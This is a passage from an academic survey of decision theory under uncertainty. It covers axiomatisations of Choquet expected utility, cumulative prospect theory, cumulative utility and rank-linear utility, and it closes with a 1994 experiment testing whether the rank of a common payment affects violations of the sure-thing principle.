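Gilboa's proof needs infinitely many states, and Sarin and Wakker's needs a wheel. Wakker's (1989) *Continuous Subjective Expected Utility with Non-Additive Probabilities* handles finitely many states without a wheel by using the richness of the outcomes. Among acts that rank the states in the same order, CEU gives each state a fixed decision weight, so it is SEU with those weights as probabilities. Wakker therefore applied Debreu's theorem on additive values separately to each ranking of the states (two for well and ill, six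 for three colours) and then joined the results. The proof is much longer than Schmeidler's because there are no lotteries to supply a utility scale at the start.

Köbberling and Wakker (2003), in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, simplified the main axiom to match how experimenters measure utility. Suppose a person has u(x) = √x, ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4, none of which the observer knows. The observer first asks which x makes (x, 0) as good as (9, 9), and the person answers 100, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. The observer then asks which x makes (x, 0) as good as (100, 9), and the person answers 289, since 0.3 × 17 = 5.1 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1.

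In both answers, a gain if well exactly makes up for losing 9 if ill. All four acts pay at least as much in health as in illness, so the same weights apply throughout, and the steps from 9 to 100 and from 100 to 289 are equal in utility. Each step raises √x by 7, from 3 to 10 and then to 17. The observer has found that the steps are equal without knowing the weights. Repeating the procedure gives a series of amounts equally spaced in utility, which psychologists call a standard sequence.

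Tradeoff consistency requires that such measurements never contradict each other. If the observer finds the two steps equal in health, they must also be equal in illness. They are equal in illness here, because (289, 100) is as good as about (1,111, 9) and (289, 289) is as good as about (1,111, 100), so each step in illness offsets the same loss in health, from about 1,111 to 289.

The restriction to one ranking is essential under CEU. Suppose the observer uses 49 if ill in place of 9. The person finds (9, 49) as good as about (235, 0), and (235, 49) as good as about (1,003, 0). The steps from 9 to 235 and from 235 to 1,003 are 12⅓ and 16⅓ in units of √x, but an observer who ignores rank would conclude that they are equal. The act (9, 49) pays more in illness, where illness has the weight 0.4, and (235, 49) pays more in health, where illness has the weight 0.7. Losing the 49 therefore lowers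 the act's value more in the second comparison.

Köbberling and Wakker prove that, under solvability, CEU holds exactly when the preference is complete and transitive, better outcomes in every state never make an act worse, tradeoffs are consistent for comonotonic acts, and every bounded standard sequence is finite. Solvability means roughly that if one outcome in a state makes an act better than a second act, and another outcome makes it worse, some outcome in between makes the two acts equally good. The capacity is then unique, and utility is unique up to scale and origin, unless only one state matters in each ranking of the states. For example, a person who looks only at the worst outcome never trades a gain in one state against a loss in another, so an observer can find the order of that person's utilities but not the distances between them.

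Two requirements keep the utility function the same across states and across rankings of the states by payoff. Consistency between states excludes someone whose utility is √x in health and logarithmic in illness, because the steps from 9 to 100 and from 100 to 289 are equal in health, but the first is larger in illness. Consistency between rankings excludes someone whose utility is √x when health has the higher payoff and another function when illness does. Köbberling and Wakker point out that checking each ranking separately would not exclude this second person, so their axiom compares measurements across rankings. The comonotonic sure-thing principle makes neither comparison and is weaker than Choquet expected utility.

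Neither requirement detects a pure difference in the scale of utility between states. Someone who values money exactly half as much when ill still meets both, and the factor of one half becomes part of the weights, as it did for Mr. Smith.

### A separate capacity for losses

The same technique covers cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It combines rank-dependent weights with an idea from their 1979 theory, that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth. Decision weights for gains come from a capacity W⁺, working down from the best gain, and those for losses come from another capacity W⁻, working up from the worst loss. The value of an act is the sum of the weighted utilities of its gains and losses, with the utility of the reference point set at 0.

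With a reference point of 60, going without insurance is a gain of 40 if the person is well and a loss of 24 if ill. Under cumulative prospect theory with linear utility, W⁺(well) = 0.3 and W⁻(ill) = 0.4, its value is 0.3 × 40 − 0.4 × 24 = 2.4, so the person prefers it to a sure 60. The weights here add up to 0.7, but under CEU they must add up to 1. If ν(well) = 0.3, illness therefore has a weight of 0.7, the value is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 24 = −4.8, and the person takes the sure 60. Cumulative prospect theory reduces to CEU when W⁻(A) = 1 − W⁺(not A) for every event A.

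Köbberling and Wakker characterise the theory, for continuous preferences, by requiring consistent tradeoffs only among comonotonic acts that have gains in the same states and losses in the same states. To connect gains and losses, they also require that an act as good as the reference point remain so when its gains are replaced by equally good gains and its losses by equally good losses. Preferences then determine both capacities uniquely. *Gains and Losses in Nonadditive Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) instead derives the theory from a version of cumulative dominance in which an act improves as larger gains become more likely and larger losses less likely. The theory still uses one utility function for all states, though the function may curve differently above and below the reference point.

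### From CEU to SEU

CEU becomes SEU exactly when the capacity is additive. If ν(A∪B) = ν(A) + ν(B) for all disjoint events, each state has the same weight whatever its rank, and the Choquet integral is an ordinary average. Dropping the comonotonic restriction from the main axiom of any of these theorems is enough to give SEU. With lotteries, for instance, independence makes a half-and-half mixture of bets on black and yellow worth the average of the two, so ½ν(B∪Y) = ½ν(B) + ½ν(Y). Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, describe the difference between full and comonotonic independence as exactly what separates expected utility from the rank-dependent models, which makes it the right thing to test.

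SEU can be derived without assuming full independence. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2025), in *Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms*, obtained it by imposing independence only on mixtures of acts that vary in opposite directions, such as (100, 36) and (36, 100). Two such acts are called anticomonotonic, meaning that they never rank two states strictly in the same order. The authors had first guessed that this restriction would lead to CEU, because Schmeidler's opposite restriction had done so.

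For someone who already follows CEU, the reason is short. Bets on two disjoint events are anticomonotonic, because no state wins both, so their values must add up, and the capacity is additive. But the theorem does not assume CEU. Suppose that the value I of an act, in units of utility, adds up over anticomonotonic acts. An act Y and its negative −Y are anticomonotonic and sum to 0, so I(−Y) = −I(Y). If X and Y are comonotonic, then X + Y and −Y are anticomonotonic and sum to X, so

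I(X) = I(X + Y) − I(Y),

and values add up over comonotonic acts too. Finally, put the states in any fixed order. Every act is the sum of one part that rises along this order and one that falls. To evaluate the sum of two arbitrary acts, group the rising parts together and the falling parts together. Each group is comonotonic and the two groups are anticomonotonic, so the values always add up.

The first step is enough to show that an investor violates independence if they would pay up to 3 for an asset that pays 10 if things go well, but would sell it short only for at least 6. Holding the asset is worth 3 to this investor, owing it is worth −6, and doing both is worth 0. Principi and colleagues conclude that defending or attacking independence requires looking only at hedges of this kind. They also prove that de Finetti's argument about certain loss needs only bets that offset one another.

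### From CEU to RDU

Knowing the probabilities is not enough to reduce CEU to RDU, because CEU does not require the person to use them. Wakker (1990), in *Under Stochastic Dominance Choquet-Expected Utility and Anticipated Utility Are Identical*, worked out what further condition is needed ("anticipated utility" was Quiggin's name for RDU). An obvious candidate is that the person is indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Then events with equal probability have equal weight, so ν(A) = φ(P(A)) for some function φ.

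But φ need not be increasing. Let P(well) = 3/4 and P(ill) = 1/4, and let ν(well) = 0.3 and ν(ill) = 0.4. No two different events have the same probability, so the condition holds trivially, yet the person would rather win 100 if ill than if well. The missing condition is stochastic dominance, which Handa's rule violates. Stochastic dominance rules out this example because a prize of 100 if well dominates the same prize if ill. Wakker proved that, when the probability is known and stochastic dominance holds, CEU and RDU are the same theory, whatever the number of states or the shape of u. With a rich enough set of states, such as a roulette wheel, equal weights for equally likely events would suffice, because the more probable of two events contains a part exactly as probable as the other, and a capacity never falls as an event grows.

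Even when no probability is given, a capacity may be an increasing transformation of one. This holds if some probability ranks all events exactly as the capacity does. The urn capacity fails this test because it reverses the order of red and black when yellow is added to both. Wakker notes that a capacity without such reversals can also fail, and that an example needs only five states.

### Probabilities without the sure-thing principle

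Savage's axioms imply both a probability and the expected-utility formula. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derived a unique probability in Savage's setting from axioms that neither assume nor imply expected utility. They call a person who satisfies these axioms probabilistically sophisticated. In Kopylov's (2003) description of the model, the person first uses subjective probabilities to turn each act into a lottery, then ranks the lotteries by a rule that need not be expected utility.

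Machina and Schmeidler drop P2 and strengthen P4. For disjoint events A and B, and x better than y, compare

(x on A; y on B; f elsewhere) with (y on A; x on B; f elsewhere).

The preference between them must not change when x and y are replaced by other prizes ranked in the same order, or when f is replaced by another act. Ellsberg's choices violate this condition, with red as A, black as B, and yellow paying 0 in one pair and 100 in the other, but Allais's choices do not. The condition assumes a common utility function by letting the prizes change, as Savage's P4 does.

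Wakker showed that a CEU maximiser who is probabilistically sophisticated in this sense follows RDU. Some probabilistically sophisticated rules are not RDU, such as one that multiplies the average amount by the average of its square root.

A person may act on a probability of this kind and still doubt it. Van Oosten and Wang discuss a person with linear utility who starts from a reference probability Q but suspects that it is wrong. This person values each act at the minimum, over alternative probabilities μ, of expected value plus a penalty. The penalty is β times the relative entropy of μ with respect to Q, which measures how far μ departs from Q. Suppose β is 100 and an act pays 100 or 0 with equal probability under Q. The minimising μ reduces the chance of 100 to about 0.27, which gives an expected value of 27 and a penalty of 11, or 38 in total. Another person who trusts Q completely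 and has the utility function −exp(−x/100) also values the act at 38, and the two agree on every other act. Both are probabilistically sophisticated, although only the second fully trusts Q.

### Doubt and pessimism with a roulette wheel

The two people behave differently once some events have known probabilities. On the wheel, the doubter maximises expected value, while the other person is still averse to risk. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, build such events into a Choquet model. Their rule is CEU with the weight of each event A calculated in two steps, as g(ν(A)). Tversky and Craig Fox had proposed this rule in 1995, and Buchak gave a different axiomatisation in 2025.

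Here ν(A) is the matching probability of A, the chance at which the person would as soon bet on the wheel as on A. For events on the wheel, it equals the true chance. The function g is increasing and transforms known chances, as φ does in RDU. For the person with weights of 0.3 for "well" and 0.4 for "ill", choices among acts that depend only on health cannot show which layer the weights come from. Bets on the wheel can:

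| Weight of a known chance p | Match for "well" | Match for "ill" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| g(p), with g(0.45) = 0.3 and g(0.55) = 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| p² | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.18 |

All three people avoid the asset at prices between 3 and 6. The person in the top row does so because they dislike unknown chances. The person in the middle row treats illness as having a chance of 0.55 and is pessimistic about all chances. The person in the bottom row is so pessimistic about known chances that unknown ones look attractive by comparison.

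On the wheel, ν is the given probability and the rule is RDU. If g(p) = p, the rule is Schmeidler's CEU, which gives expected utility when the chances are known. If ν is additive, the rule is RDU for every act and the person is probabilistically sophisticated. If both conditions hold, the rule is SEU. Van Oosten and Wang prove that ν is additive exactly when adding an event C, disjoint from both A and B, to each of them never changes which of the two the person would rather bet on.

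The model also separates a taste for averaging from a dislike of unknown chances. In Schmeidler's model, a person who always likes mixing equally good acts has a convex capacity, and so dislikes unknown chances. Van Oosten and Wang construct an example of a person who always likes averaging the payments of equally good acts, but whose matching probabilities for an event and its complement add up to more than 1, which indicates a preference for unknown chances. The convexity of g produces the taste for averaging and is strong enough to hide this preference.

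Their axioms include monotonicity, continuity, and indifference between wheel acts with the same probabilities. The main one is Schmeidler's comonotonic independence, which requires mixing acts. Because their outcomes are not lotteries, they cannot mix them by probability, so they define the midpoint of two amounts by preference. For example, a person with u(x) = √x and g(1/2) = 1/4 is indifferent between an even chance of 100 or 0 and a coin toss between two sure sums, one as good as an even chance of 100 or 25 and the other as good as an even chance of 25 or 0. Both have a value of 2.5, and no amount other than 25 gives this indifference, so 25 is the midpoint of 100 and 0. They mix two acts by taking the midpoint of their payments in every state.

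The axiom uses the same midpoints, measured once with a coin, whether the person is well or ill, so it assumes that 25 is halfway in utility between 0 and 100 in both states. For the person who needs a treatment costing 20, the midpoint is below 20 in illness and above 20 in health, so a single measurement cannot be right for both.

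## Cumulative utility: dropping additivity and state-independence together, 1996

Every derivation of Choquet expected utility contains some axiom that compares outcomes across states. The person whose treatment costs 20 violates these axioms. Chew and Wakker (1996), in *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle*, did without such comparisons. Their only restriction on tradeoffs is Savage's P2, applied to comonotonic acts. The resulting rule, cumulative utility, requires neither additive weights nor the same utility function in every state.

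Their principle concerns an event A on which two acts pay the same. For any amounts x and y and any acts f and g,

(x on A; f elsewhere) ≽ (x on A; g elsewhere) exactly when (y on A; f elsewhere) ≽ (y on A; g elsewhere),

provided that every two of these four acts are comonotonic. Without the proviso this is P2. With it, the common payment can change only if A keeps its place in the ranking of the states. Like Schmeidler's comonotonic independence, the principle permits Ellsberg's choices. Allais's choices do not violate it either, since ticket 1 pays more than tickets 12 to 100 under C and less under B. Rank-dependent utility, Choquet expected utility and cumulative prospect theory all satisfy the principle. Chew and Wakker looked for the most general rule that does.

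### Weight and utility in one function

Cumulative utility replaces the product ν(A)u(x) with a single function W(x,A). For a positive amount x, W(x,A) is the value of a bet that pays x on A and nothing elsewhere. Chew and Wakker call W an outcome-dependent capacity. They require that W(0,A) = 0 for every event A and that, for every nonzero x, W(x,S) is nonzero and the ratio W(x,A)/W(x,S) is a capacity, where S is the whole state space. Each nonzero amount x therefore has its own capacity, and W(x,S) acts as the utility of x.

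For an act that pays x₁ on A₁, x₂ on A₂ and so on, from the best payment to the worst,

CU(f) = Σ [W(x_j, A₁∪…∪A_j) − W(x_j, A₁∪…∪A_{j−1})].

As in the Choquet integral, each term compares getting x_j or better with getting something strictly better, but both parts of the term now use the capacity for x_j.

Take the states "well" and "ill", amounts from 0 to 100, and

W(x,well) = 0.5√x, W(x,ill) = 0.01x, W(x,both) = √x.

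The act that pays 100 if well and 25 if ill has the value

W(100,well) + W(25,both) − W(25,well) = 5 + 5 − 2.5 = 7.5,

and the act that pays 25 if well and 100 if ill has the value

W(100,ill) + W(25,both) − W(25,ill) = 1 + 5 − 0.25 = 5.75.

One can also calculate both values by starting from the worst payment. A sure 25 is worth 5. Raising it to 100 in health adds 2.5, and raising it to 100 in illness adds 0.75.

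For a bet that pays x on illness, the weight of "ill" is W(x,ill)/W(x,both) = 0.01√x, which is 0.05 for a prize of 25 and 0.1 for a prize of 100. The weight of "well" is 0.5 for every prize. Under CEU, neither weight could depend on the prize.

### The theorem

Chew and Wakker call an event essential if it is not null. Their main theorem covers acts with finitely many payments, where a payment can be any amount of money, positive or negative, and it assumes that there are three disjoint essential events. Preferences then follow cumulative utility, with W continuous in x and jointly monotonic, exactly when four conditions hold:

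- preferences are complete and transitive;
- raising the payment on an essential event always makes an act strictly better, which is joint monotonicity;
- sufficiently small changes in the payments never reverse a strict preference;
- the comonotonic sure-thing principle holds.

Joint monotonicity means that W(x,B) − W(x,A) strictly increases with x whenever B consists of A and a further essential event. In the example, W(x,both) − W(x,ill) = √x − 0.01x, which rises until x reaches 2,500. W is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, because requiring W(0,A) = 0 fixes the constants that Debreu's theorem leaves free.

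Joint monotonicity requires an event that matters at one rank to matter at every rank. A person who looks only at the worst outcome violates this condition, since raising the best payment does not make an act better for them. So does someone whose φ reaches 1 at a probability of one half. The formula with W(x,A) = ν(A)u(x) fits both people's preferences, but the theorem does not cover them.

Chew and Wakker extend the result to bounded acts with infinitely many payments by enclosing each such act between simpler ones, the method that Wakker and Zank later used for state-dependent utility. They also show that it is enough to require the principle only where the common payment is the highest or the lowest in the acts concerned.

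### Joining the rankings

Like Wakker's derivation of CEU, the proof treats each ranking of the states separately and then connects the results. Dividing "well" by the weather gives three states, "dry" (well on a dry day), "wet" (well on a wet day) and "ill". Acts that pay most in dry, less in wet and least in ill are all comonotonic, so P2 holds among them. Debreu's theorem then suggests that their value is a sum of three functions, one for each state.

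However, Debreu assumed that every combination of payments is available, while the acts in one ranking fill only a wedge of that space. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, extended the result to such wedges and argued that earlier writers had underestimated the difficulties. One difficulty is that values can become infinite at the edge of the wedge. In an example from Chew and Wakker, payments lie between −1 and 1, and an act is worth ln(1 + its highest payment) plus the sum of its other payments. Every act has a finite value except the one that pays −1 in every state, whose value is minus infinity. The preferences are well behaved, yet W(−1,A) cannot be a number. Allowing all amounts of money avoids this problem because there is then no worst payment.

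At this stage each of the six rankings has its own additive values. Chew and Wakker put these on a common scale by giving a payment of 0 the value 0 on every event, and a sure payment of 1 the value 1. They still have to prove that every other sure amount has the same value under all six rankings.

An act that pays the same on wet and ill belongs to both the ranking dry–wet–ill and the ranking dry–ill–wet. On such acts, both sets of values express the same preferences as a sum of two terms, one for "dry" and one for "wet or ill". Additive values are unique once their scale and constants are fixed, so the two rankings must give these acts, including the constant acts, the same value. In the same way, dry–ill–wet and ill–dry–wet share the acts that pay the same on dry and ill. A chain of such exchanges leads from any ranking to any other, so all rankings give the constant acts the same value.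 The theorem needs a third essential event because there is no such chain with only two states, where the acts that pay more in health and those that pay more in illness share only the constant acts.

Every act is as good as some sure amount, and each sure amount now has the same value under every ranking, so the values of any two acts are comparable. Defining W(x,A) as the value of a bet on A with prize x gives the formula. When dry ranks above wet, for instance, a payment of x on wet contributes the value of a bet on "dry or wet" minus the value of a bet on dry, both with prize x. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Combining additive representations on subsets into an overall representation*, proved a joining theorem for any collection of rankings.

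### Why W does not split

Choices among acts do not fix how W(x,A) factors into a weight ν(A) and a utility u_A(x) that depends on the event, because a change in the utility can offset any change in the weight. The same is true of p(s)u_s(x). For example, W(x,ill) = 0.01x may be a weight of 0.1 and a utility of 0.1x, or a weight of 0.4 and a utility of 0.025x. Chew and Wakker conclude that only the product is meaningful.

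Dropping additivity adds a further ambiguity, because 0.01x can also be written as 0.01√x × √x. This describes a person who has the same utility for money in both states and gives illness more weight as the stake rises. On the other reading, the weight of illness is constant and money has a different kind of value to a sick person. Both readings imply the same choices, though a doctor or an insurer might care a good deal which is true.

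The rule is also more general than the notation u_A suggests. It attaches a utility to every event, and the utility for a large event need not be an average of the utilities for its parts. In the example, W(x,both) is √x, although W(x,ill) is linear in x. A model with one capacity and one utility function per state is a different proposal, which ranks the states by utility instead of by money.

If W is additive over events, so that W(x,A∪B) = W(x,A) + W(x,B) for disjoint A and B, the two parts of each term in the formula differ by exactly W(x_j,A_j). The events that rank higher drop out, and

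CU(f) = Σ W(x_j, A_j).

This is state-dependent SEU, where V_s(x) = W(x,{s}). The insurance customer who values money half as much in illness has W(x,well) = 0.8√x, W(x,ill) = 0.1√x and W(x,both) = 0.9√x. The example with W(x,ill) = 0.01x is not additive, because 0.5√x + 0.01x is less than √x for every amount in the range.

Cumulative prospect theory is another special case, in which the capacity depends on the sign of the outcome but not on its size. The person in the earlier example has linear utility and a reference point of 60, and gives "well" a weight of 0.3 for gains and "ill" a weight of 0.4 for losses. So W(x,well) is 0.3x when x is a gain and 0.6x when x is a loss, and W(x,both) is x. A gain of 40 if well and a loss of 24 if ill has the value 12 + (−24 + 14.4) = 2.4, as before.

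Chew and Wakker suggest widening the reference point into a normal range of outcomes. Inside the range the person follows expected utility, and non-additive weights apply only to extreme outcomes. To keep W continuous, these weights should apply only to the part of the utility that lies beyond the range.

### Four models and two questions

The three states dry, wet and ill are enough to show how far cumulative utility departs from SEU. Let

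W(x,dry) = 0.45√x, W(x,wet) = 0.05√x, W(x,dry or wet) = 0.5√x.

Adding illness to "dry or wet" raises W to √x. Adding it to dry alone, to wet alone or to the empty event raises W by 0.01x. When outcomes don't depend on the weather, this person has the same preferences as the person in the two-state example.

This person violates P4. They would rather bet on illness than on wet for a prize of 100, since 1 exceeds 0.5, but on wet for a prize of 4, since 0.1 exceeds 0.04.

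They also violate P2. Let f pay 100 on wet and nothing if ill, and let g pay 16 in both cases. If both acts pay 100 on dry, f is worth 5 and g is worth 6.7. If both pay nothing on dry, f is worth 0.5 and g is worth 0.36. The payment of 16 in illness adds 2 to the value of g when dry pays 100, but only 0.16 when dry pays nothing. The comonotonic principle allows the reversal because illness ranks below dry in the first version of g and above it in the second.

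The two violations are independent of each other, and together they sort the models:

| | Ranking of bets does not depend on the stake | Ranking of bets may depend on the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Sure-thing principle holds for all acts | SEU: W(x,A) = p(A)u(x) | State-dependent SEU: W(x,A) = Σ V_s(x) over the states s in A |
| Sure-thing principle holds only for comonotonic acts | CEU: W(x,A) = ν(A)u(x) | Cumulative utility: W(x,A) |

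The answers to the two questions are necessary for each model but not always sufficient. The theorem above lists the other conditions for cumulative utility. For state-dependent SEU with finitely many states, Debreu's theorem adds continuity, a strict preference for more money and at least three non-null states. Wakker and Zank assume that states can always be divided further, and they describe their result as a counterpart to that of Machina and Schmeidler, who dropped P2 instead of P4.

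P4 is enough for SEU if the states are as finely divisible as in Savage's theory. With few states, ranking bets is too coarse a test. Suppose that V_well(x) = 0.5√x and V_ill(x) = 0.01x, and that the person adds the two. They prefer to bet on being well for any pair of prizes between 0 and 100, so P4 holds. But the step from 25 to 100 is worth as much as the step from 0 to 25 in health, and three times as much in illness.

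*Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility* (Wakker, 1984) identified the condition that closes this gap for money bets on finitely many states. The cardinal character of the person's appreciation of money must not depend on the state. Experimenters can test this by comparing steps, as in the example.

Few outcomes cause trouble as well. Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, adapts an example that Kraft and colleagues published in 1959. There are five states and two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the person ranks acts by a capacity. Adding the same event to two others never reverses their order, so P2 and P4 both hold. Yet the person ranks

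- states 1 and 3 below state 4;
- states 1 and 4 below states 2 and 3;
- states 3 and 4 below states 1 and 5;
- states 2 and 5 below states 1, 3 and 4.

Across the four comparisons, the lower-ranked events contain states 1, 3 and 4 twice each and states 2 and 5 once each, and so do the higher-ranked events. Any probability would therefore give the two groups of events the same total, but each comparison requires the lower-ranked event to have a lower probability. So no probability fits this person's choices, even though they satisfy CEU, P2 and P4.

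Wakker proved that such cases cannot arise if the possible utilities fill an interval and at least three disjoint events are not null, or if the capacity takes every value between the weights of any event and an event containing it. Under either condition, a CEU maximiser who satisfies P2 in full must follow SEU. For finitely many states, the proof uses Debreu's theorem. P2 gives additive values V_s, and within any one ranking of the states CEU also gives additive values, each equal to a decision weight times u. Additive values are unique up to scale and constants, so every V_s is a fixed multiple of u, and these multiples are the probabilities.

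CEU requires the most conditions beyond those in the table. Even if the states are finely divisible, comonotonic P2 and P4 do not suffice, and the person's preferences must also satisfy either Wakker's consistency of tradeoffs among comonotonic acts or Gilboa's P2*. The gap between P4 and these conditions is easiest to see when the person knows the probabilities.

Cumulative utility is the most permissive model in the table, but in 2009 Mark Machina described plausible choices that both it and CEU rule out.

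### Known probabilities: rank-linear utility

Suppose that a person knows the probability P(A) of every event and respects stochastic dominance. Two events with the same probability must then be equally good bets for any prize. If one can divide every event with positive probability into less likely ones, it follows that W(x,A) depends on A only through its probability. Cumulative utility becomes

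Σ [ψ(x_j, p₁ + … + p_j) − ψ(x_j, p₁ + … + p_{j−1})],

where ψ(x,p) is the value of a chance p of winning x. This is rank-linear utility, and rank-dependent utility is the case ψ(x,p) = φ(p)u(x). It does not let utility vary with the state, because a person who respects stochastic dominance does not care in which state a payment comes, only how likely it is. What remains is that the weight of a probability may vary with the amount at stake. Dominance holds strictly if ψ(x,q) − ψ(x,p) strictly increases with x whenever q is greater than p.

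Rank-linear utility always satisfies P4, since the more probable event is the better bet at any stake. It also satisfies comonotonic P2, but it is not a Choquet integral of one utility function unless ψ is a product. In the top row of the table, ψ is additive in the probabilities, so half of any chance is worth half as much and ψ(x,p) must be the product p × u(x), which is expected utility.

Uzi Segal proposed the rule in 1984. In Segal (1989), *Anticipated utility*, the value of a lottery is the size of an area on a graph with money on one axis and probability on the other. The area contains every point (t,q) for which the chance of getting at least t is q or more. Under expected utility, the size of each small rectangle in the area is its height in probability times the utility gained across its width. Rank-dependent utility first transforms the probabilities by φ. Under rank-linear utility,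 each rectangle can have any positive size, whatever the sizes of its neighbours. Segal published a correction to his proof in 1993, after Wakker had found counterexamples.

A person can therefore be pessimistic about modest sums and optimistic about large ones. Suppose that a small step in wealth with chance p has weight p² below 100 and √p above 100, so that certain steps count in full. Someone who has 10 will pay at most 0.005 for a 1% chance of winning 50, far less than the ticket's average payout of 0.5. With 100, the same person will pay up to about 4.5. With linear utility and a single φ, the person would pay the same for the ticket at both levels of wealth.

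Green and Jullien (1988), in *Ordinal Independence in Non-Linear Utility Theory*, proposed that this flexibility explains an observation by Milton Friedman and Savage, that people's taste for risk seems to depend on how much they already have. They held that rank-dependent utility cannot explain it. Their main axiom, ordinal independence, concerns two lotteries that agree on all outcomes above some amount, or on all outcomes below it. Replacing this shared tail with another shared tail must not change the preference. They thought the axiom psychologically natural because people simplify a comparison by ignoring what the options have in common. The axiom corresponds to the weak form of comonotonic P2 in which only the highest or the lowest payment changes.

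They also characterised risk aversion for smooth preferences. At any percentile of the lottery, an extra unit of money must add no more to the lottery's value than the unit before it, and a given unit must add no more at a high percentile than at a low one. Under rank-dependent utility, these conditions reduce to a concave u and a convex φ, so a person can satisfy or violate each one separately for the whole range of money. Under rank-linear utility, a person may satisfy them for some amounts of money but not for others.

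Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, derived rank-linear utility differently. They consider N equally likely states and the sure amount that could replace the payments in some of them. Under expected utility, this amount does not depend on the payments in the other states. Chew and Epstein require this independence only when changes in the other payments preserve the ranking of the states by payment. All these derivations can skip the hardest part of Chew and Wakker's proof. Since only the payments and their probabilities matter, one can rearrange any act so that payments run from best in the first state to worst in the last, and a single ranking of the states is then enough.

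### Weights that depend on the worth of the whole act

In cumulative utility the capacity varies from one payment to the next within the same act. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, lets it vary with the act's overall worth instead. His acts pay lotteries, as Anscombe and Aumann's do, and he measures their utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1. For every level v strictly between 0 and 1 there is a capacity ν_v, and the certainty equivalent of an act, in units of utility, is the level v at which

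Choquet integral of the act with respect to ν_v = v.

The value of an act therefore appears on both sides of the equation. Ozbek's axioms ensure that the equation has exactly one solution for every act except the two acts that yield the worst or the best utility in every state.

Suppose that at level v the weight of "well" is 0.3 and the weight of "ill" is 0.2 + 0.5v. An act with utility 1 if ill and 0 if well is worth 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. An act with utility 1 if ill and 0.5 if well is worth 0.8, because the weight of "ill" at that level is 0.6 and 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Both acts pay the same in illness, but the weight of "ill" rises from 0.4 to 0.6 because the second act is better overall. Under cumulative utility, the payment x in illness would contribute W(x,ill) to both acts.

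Conversely, if an act pays 90, 60 and 30, Ozbek's rule applies one capacity to all three payments, while cumulative utility may use a different one for each. In Ozbek's model, two acts that share a payment can have different capacities, but two acts of equal worth must have the same one. Both models include CEU as a special case, but neither contains the other.

An observer can recover the capacity from simple comparisons. If an act that gives v + a on A and v − b elsewhere is as good as a sure v, then

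ν_v(A) = b/(a + b).

The second act above gives 0.2 more than 0.8 if ill and 0.3 less if well, so the weight of illness at that level is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Repeating the measurement at other levels shows how the weight changes with the level. The measurements must be in units of utility, which lotteries between the best and worst prizes provide directly.

The model's main axiom is a weakened form of comonotonic independence. If two comonotonic acts are equally good, every mixture of them must be just as good, and if one is better, a mixture must rank strictly between them. Full comonotonic independence would make ν_v the same at every utility level v, which gives CEU. Requiring the weakened axiom for all pairs of acts, comonotonic or not, makes every ν_v additive, so the person has a probability that may change with v. This model was known from earlier work on betweenness. If ν_v is both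 additive and the same at every level, the result is SEU. Ozbek's own table therefore has four models, classified by whether the weights are additive and whether they depend on the level of utility.

Adding the same utility to every state is a simple test of whether the capacity varies with the utility level. In the example, an act with utility 0.5 if ill and 0 if well is worth about 0.13. Adding 0.5 in both states raises its worth to 0.8, an increase of about 0.67 rather than 0.5. Ozbek proves that such additions raise the worth of every act by exactly the amount added if and only if the capacity is the same at every utility level. Where each ν_v is convex, one can also describe a change in the capacity as a change in its core. One cannot tell from the choices whether the person then perceives more uncertainty or merely dislikes it more.

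Chew and Epstein had combined the two ideas in 1989 for known probabilities. In their implicit rank-linear utility, ψ depends on the payment, its probability and the value of the whole lottery, so their model includes rank-linear utility as a special case. Ozbek credits their earlier work and claims that using a single capacity for each level when the probabilities are unknown is new.

Ozbek's theorem keeps state-independence. If the person had a separate utility function for each state, one would first need a common scale for these functions, because the capacity applies to the states in order of utility. Doubling the utilities in illness could move illness from the lowest-ranked state under an act to the highest. Chew and Wakker need no such scale, since they order the states by how much money the act pays in each.

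## Experiments and field estimates, 1994 to 2026

Rank-dependent utility, Choquet expected utility and cumulative utility allow violations of the sure-thing principle only when changing the common payment also changes its rank. If these theories describe people better than expected utility does, people should violate the principle more often in those cases than in comonotonic ones, where the rank stays the same. Wakker and colleagues tested this in 1994 with 84 psychology students at the University of North Carolina.

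### Does the rank of the common payment matter?

Each student chose between two gambles on the draw of a card numbered 1 to 100, and the experimenters played out one of the chosen gambles for real money. The gambles came in six sets of four pairs. Within a set only the common payment changed. In the first set the payments, in dollars, were:

| Cards | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
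| 1 to 55 | common payment | common payment |
| 56 to 80 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| 81 to 100 | 7.00 | 9.00 |

The common payment was 0.50, 3.50, 6.50 or 9.50. It is still the lowest payment when raised from 0.50 to 3.50, so all the theories rule out a switch between the safer and the riskier gamble. Raising it to 6.50 makes it the middle payment, and raising it to 9.50 makes it the highest. Expected utility also rules out a switch at these two steps, but the rank-dependent theories allow one.

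Every student faced each pair twice. Wakker and colleagues counted a strong violation when a student chose one gamble both times in one pair and the other gamble both times in the next. If rank made no difference, a third of the 95 strong violations, about 32, should have fallen in the comonotonic comparisons, and 33 did. Of the 613 weaker violations, in which the student wavered in one of the two pairs, 205 were comonotonic, against an expected 204.

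The students also contradicted themselves in a third of the repeated pairs, so many of these violations must be mistakes. A 21% chance of choosing against one's true preference would produce that rate, since 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 is about 1/3. Such mistakes alone would yield about 56 strong violations in the 1,008 comparisons where rank changed. The experiment recorded 62, from which Wakker and colleagues estimate only 18 true violations. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting curve predicts 504. Using a single error rate for everyone is a simplification, because people err more when two gambles are close, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

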